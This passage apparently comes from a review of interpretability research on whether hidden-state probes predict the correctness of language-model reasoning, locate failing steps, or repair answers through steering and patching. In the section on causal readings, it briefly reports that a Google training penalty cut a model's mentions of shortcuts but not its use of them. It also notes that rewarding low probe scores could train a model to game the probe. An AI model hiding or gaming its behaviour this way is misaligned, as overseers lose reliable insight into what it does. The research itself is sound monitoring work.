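Checking the final answer gives only one label for a long solution. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a program can label each step. The player receives six numbers and a target, combines two numbers at a time, and may go back after a bad move. In a smaller example, the numbers are 2, 3 and 10 and the target is 23. Multiplying 2 by 10 leaves 20 and 3, which add up to 23. Adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 10, which cannot make 23, so the player has to go back.

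Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with only 3 million parameters on worked solutions that include such dead ends, and it solved 71% of new puzzles. From early in a solution, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. The late result is less surprising than the early ones, because by then the model has written out most of its solution.

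They also labelled each position by whether the target was still reachable, which is close to labelling whether a step in the model's own reasoning is correct. However, their printed example of a dead end is wrong. The target 425 can be reached from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, since 450 − (50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10) = 425. The error may be confined to the example, but if the labels contain similar errors, the results on reachability are less reliable.

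The directions that separated right from wrong solutions were most stable across token positions at attention heads. This stability makes it easier to apply the same probe throughout a solution. At the same heads, the directions for reachability and final correctness had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the two properties are related in the model but not interchangeable.

The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of direction: probe weights, differences between averages, and vectors optimised to make a right final answer more likely. When they steered attention heads, no setting corrected more than five of 256 answers, and the settings that corrected five also made three or four right answers wrong. Steering all 22 heads with the probe weights corrected three answers and made seven wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

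The model fails on about 29% of puzzles, so roughly 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong without steering. Steering corrected five of these and spoiled three or four correct ones, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one. It is also unclear why steering should have helped, since adding the same vector in every puzzle gives the model no information about which two numbers to combine. If a direction represents being on track, pushing the model along it might only make it continue with an approach that won't work. Kirin, whose attempts to improve a model's answers also failed, compares the signal to a fuel gauge, whose needle can be moved without adding fuel.

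A better test of whether the model uses such a signal would be to steer it towards "off track" when it is on track and see whether it goes back. Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed how often the model went back, but they found no consistent signs of better reasoning. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a test of this kind on the decision to answer a question or decline. Steering changed how often models declined, and changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect. So models can use an internal signal about their own reliability, even if changing that signal doesn't make them more reliable.

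### Finding the step where a solution fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define the failing step in a long solution as the one after which the model can no longer recover. They stop a failed solution at various points and have the model finish it several times from each. If six of eight attempts succeed from the end of step 11, but none succeed from step 12 or any later step, the solution became unrecoverable at step 12. Some solutions are unrecoverable from the start because the problem is too hard, and others remain recoverable to the end although the model happened to finish badly.

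In one study of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics, a probe trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or changes course, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe scored higher, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance.

The probe was least useful when a single step had ruined the solution. In the 8B model, it rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the failed solutions that were still recoverable at the end. A second probe, trained differently on the same internal states, ranked the two groups in the opposite order, so a low score can mean different things depending on the probe's training.

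To locate the step, they compared probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps $L$:

$$\text{predicted step} = \text{round}\left(f\,(L-1)\right)$$

With $f = 0.75$, the rule predicts step 15 of a 21-step solution, and the prediction counts as right if the true step is between 13 and 17. The rule does well because solutions tend to become unrecoverable late, typically 70–75% of the way through. On 2,289 failed solutions from the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five such probes beat it under one of two training setups, so the states probably contain a little information about the step that length does not.

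These results may understate what a probe could do, because the labels depend on only 4 to 16 attempts from each point, and because the researchers read the final step's state at a position that belonged to an earlier step in about half of the solutions. Repeatedly finishing the solution from different points located the failing step to within two steps in 80% of cases. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, since the search used the same attempts that had defined the failing step.

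The first mistake in a solution may come well before the point where the model can no longer recover. To find that mistake, Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, average the model's internal state over each step and track how it moves from one step to the next. A jump that is unusual compared with the movement in correct reasoning suggests an error. They use labelled steps to learn what an unusual jump looks like, then train a detector that needs only the internal states. Their method treats every step after the first mistake as wrong, which suits solutions that build on the error but not those in which the model notices and corrects it.

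### Right answers from the states of failed solutions

Failed solutions can contain hidden states that lead to the right answer when copied into another prompt. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model got 84.6% right when it wrote out its reasoning and 8.7% when it had to answer immediately. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the written reasoning into the last position of the immediate-answer prompt and let the model continue.

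At least one such patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that the model had got wrong in writing. But the researchers tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers, or nearly 3,000 patches for a solution of average length. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% of these patches still worked. The states therefore matter, but a fair comparison for the 99.5% would be the share of problems for which at least one of 3,000 random vectors works.

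It is also unclear what the successful patches transferred. The model's answer was right 62.5% of the time when a patch made it write out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when a patch made it give just an answer. Many patches may simply have carried over the instruction to work step by step, giving the model a second attempt at a problem it could often solve. Showing that a failed solution contained the answer would require comparing these patches with an ordinary second attempt.

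The experiment does show that copying a whole state can leave the output coherent. But both runs concerned the same question, and the researchers inserted the state before the model began its answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues patched a solution already in progress.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches gave the right answer, $c^+$, and those whose patches gave a wrong one, $c^-$. They then turned the last state of the prompt towards

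$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

This raised the accuracy of immediate answers from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen2.5-7B. Written reasoning reached 69% and 77% accuracy, respectively, and used about ten times as many tokens.

A user couldn't obtain these gains, because building the direction requires the right answer. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes", states that make the model output "yes" go into $c^+$ and states that make it output "no" go into $c^-$, so the direction may just encode "yes". On GSM8K the model produced short calculations after the change, so there the direction did more than supply a word. But averaging the directions for all the questions in a task gave no improvement (46% and 50%), and predicting the direction from the prompt didn't work either. These experiments show that a model's state can be moved to one that leads to the right answer, but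 they provide no way to recognise that state without already knowing the answer.

### Must a reading be causal to be trusted?

Yuan and colleagues compare their probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. They mean this as a limitation, but it is also a good argument for using the probe. A doctor can still learn from a thermometer reading because the infection causes both the fever and the other symptoms. Similarly, a hard problem might cause both an unusual internal state and a wrong answer, and the state would then predict the error without contributing to it.

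Such a by-product is a weak signal because it can change without the outcome changing. Paracetamol lowers a fever without curing the infection, so a doctor who looked only at the thermometer would be wrongly reassured. For a model, a new task or further training could have this effect. When Yuan and colleagues applied probes trained on MATH to multiple-choice science questions, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.55. If developers rewarded a model for low error scores, training might lower the scores without improving the answers, much as the penalty in Google's training run reduced how often the model mentioned shortcuts but not how often it took them.

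A state that the model relies on should be harder to separate from its decisions. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested whether probes that read such a state are more robust. They asked models to write programs and then to judge with "Yes" or "No" whether each program was correct. The judgements were often wrong, so they tried to predict which ones to trust. One probe read the whole internal state, and another read only a six-dimensional part, found with DAS, that controls the judgement.

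The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use software libraries:

| What predicts whether the judgement is right | Same programming language | New programming language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's "Yes" or "No" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
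| Probe on the whole state | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the part that controls the judgement | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The causal part transferred better between programming languages. Averaged over all pairs of languages, it beat the best non-causal method for each pair by 0.04, and random parts of the same size did much worse. But it did no better than guessing when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, and in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, it had no reliable advantage even between programming languages. Causal evidence is therefore a reason to expect somewhat better transfer, but each new setting still needs testing.

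Causal evidence can show what controls a model's decision, which may be wrong. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying the chosen part of the state produced the intended judgement 91–95% of the time, yet reading that part predicted whether the judgement was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58. So the part that controlled the answer "Yes" barely distinguished a correct "Yes" from a mistaken one. A by-product that reflects the problem's difficulty could be more informative about whether to trust the answer.

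How much causal evidence a reading needs therefore depends on its use:

| Use of the reading | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Deciding which answers to check or withhold | A good record on similar problems, and better predictions than length, stated confidence or the text provide |
| Choosing between solutions to the same problem | A good record within problems, where difficulty is equal |
| Directing a reviewer to the failing step | Tests on labelled steps, including a comparison with a rule based on length |
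| Monitoring a new task or a retrained model | New labelled tests in that setting, even if the state is causal |
| Explaining why the model reached its answer | Interventions that change the answer in the predicted direction |
| Repairing the solution | An intervention that raises accuracy more than a random one does, without using the right answer |

Withholding doubtful answers doesn't require causal evidence. When Kirin used a probe to withhold the least promising 30% of finished answers, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 percentage points. To support the claim that a model is aware of its errors, however, Yuan and colleagues would need to show that the model acts on the state their probe reads, for instance by checking its work more often when they push that state towards "wrong".
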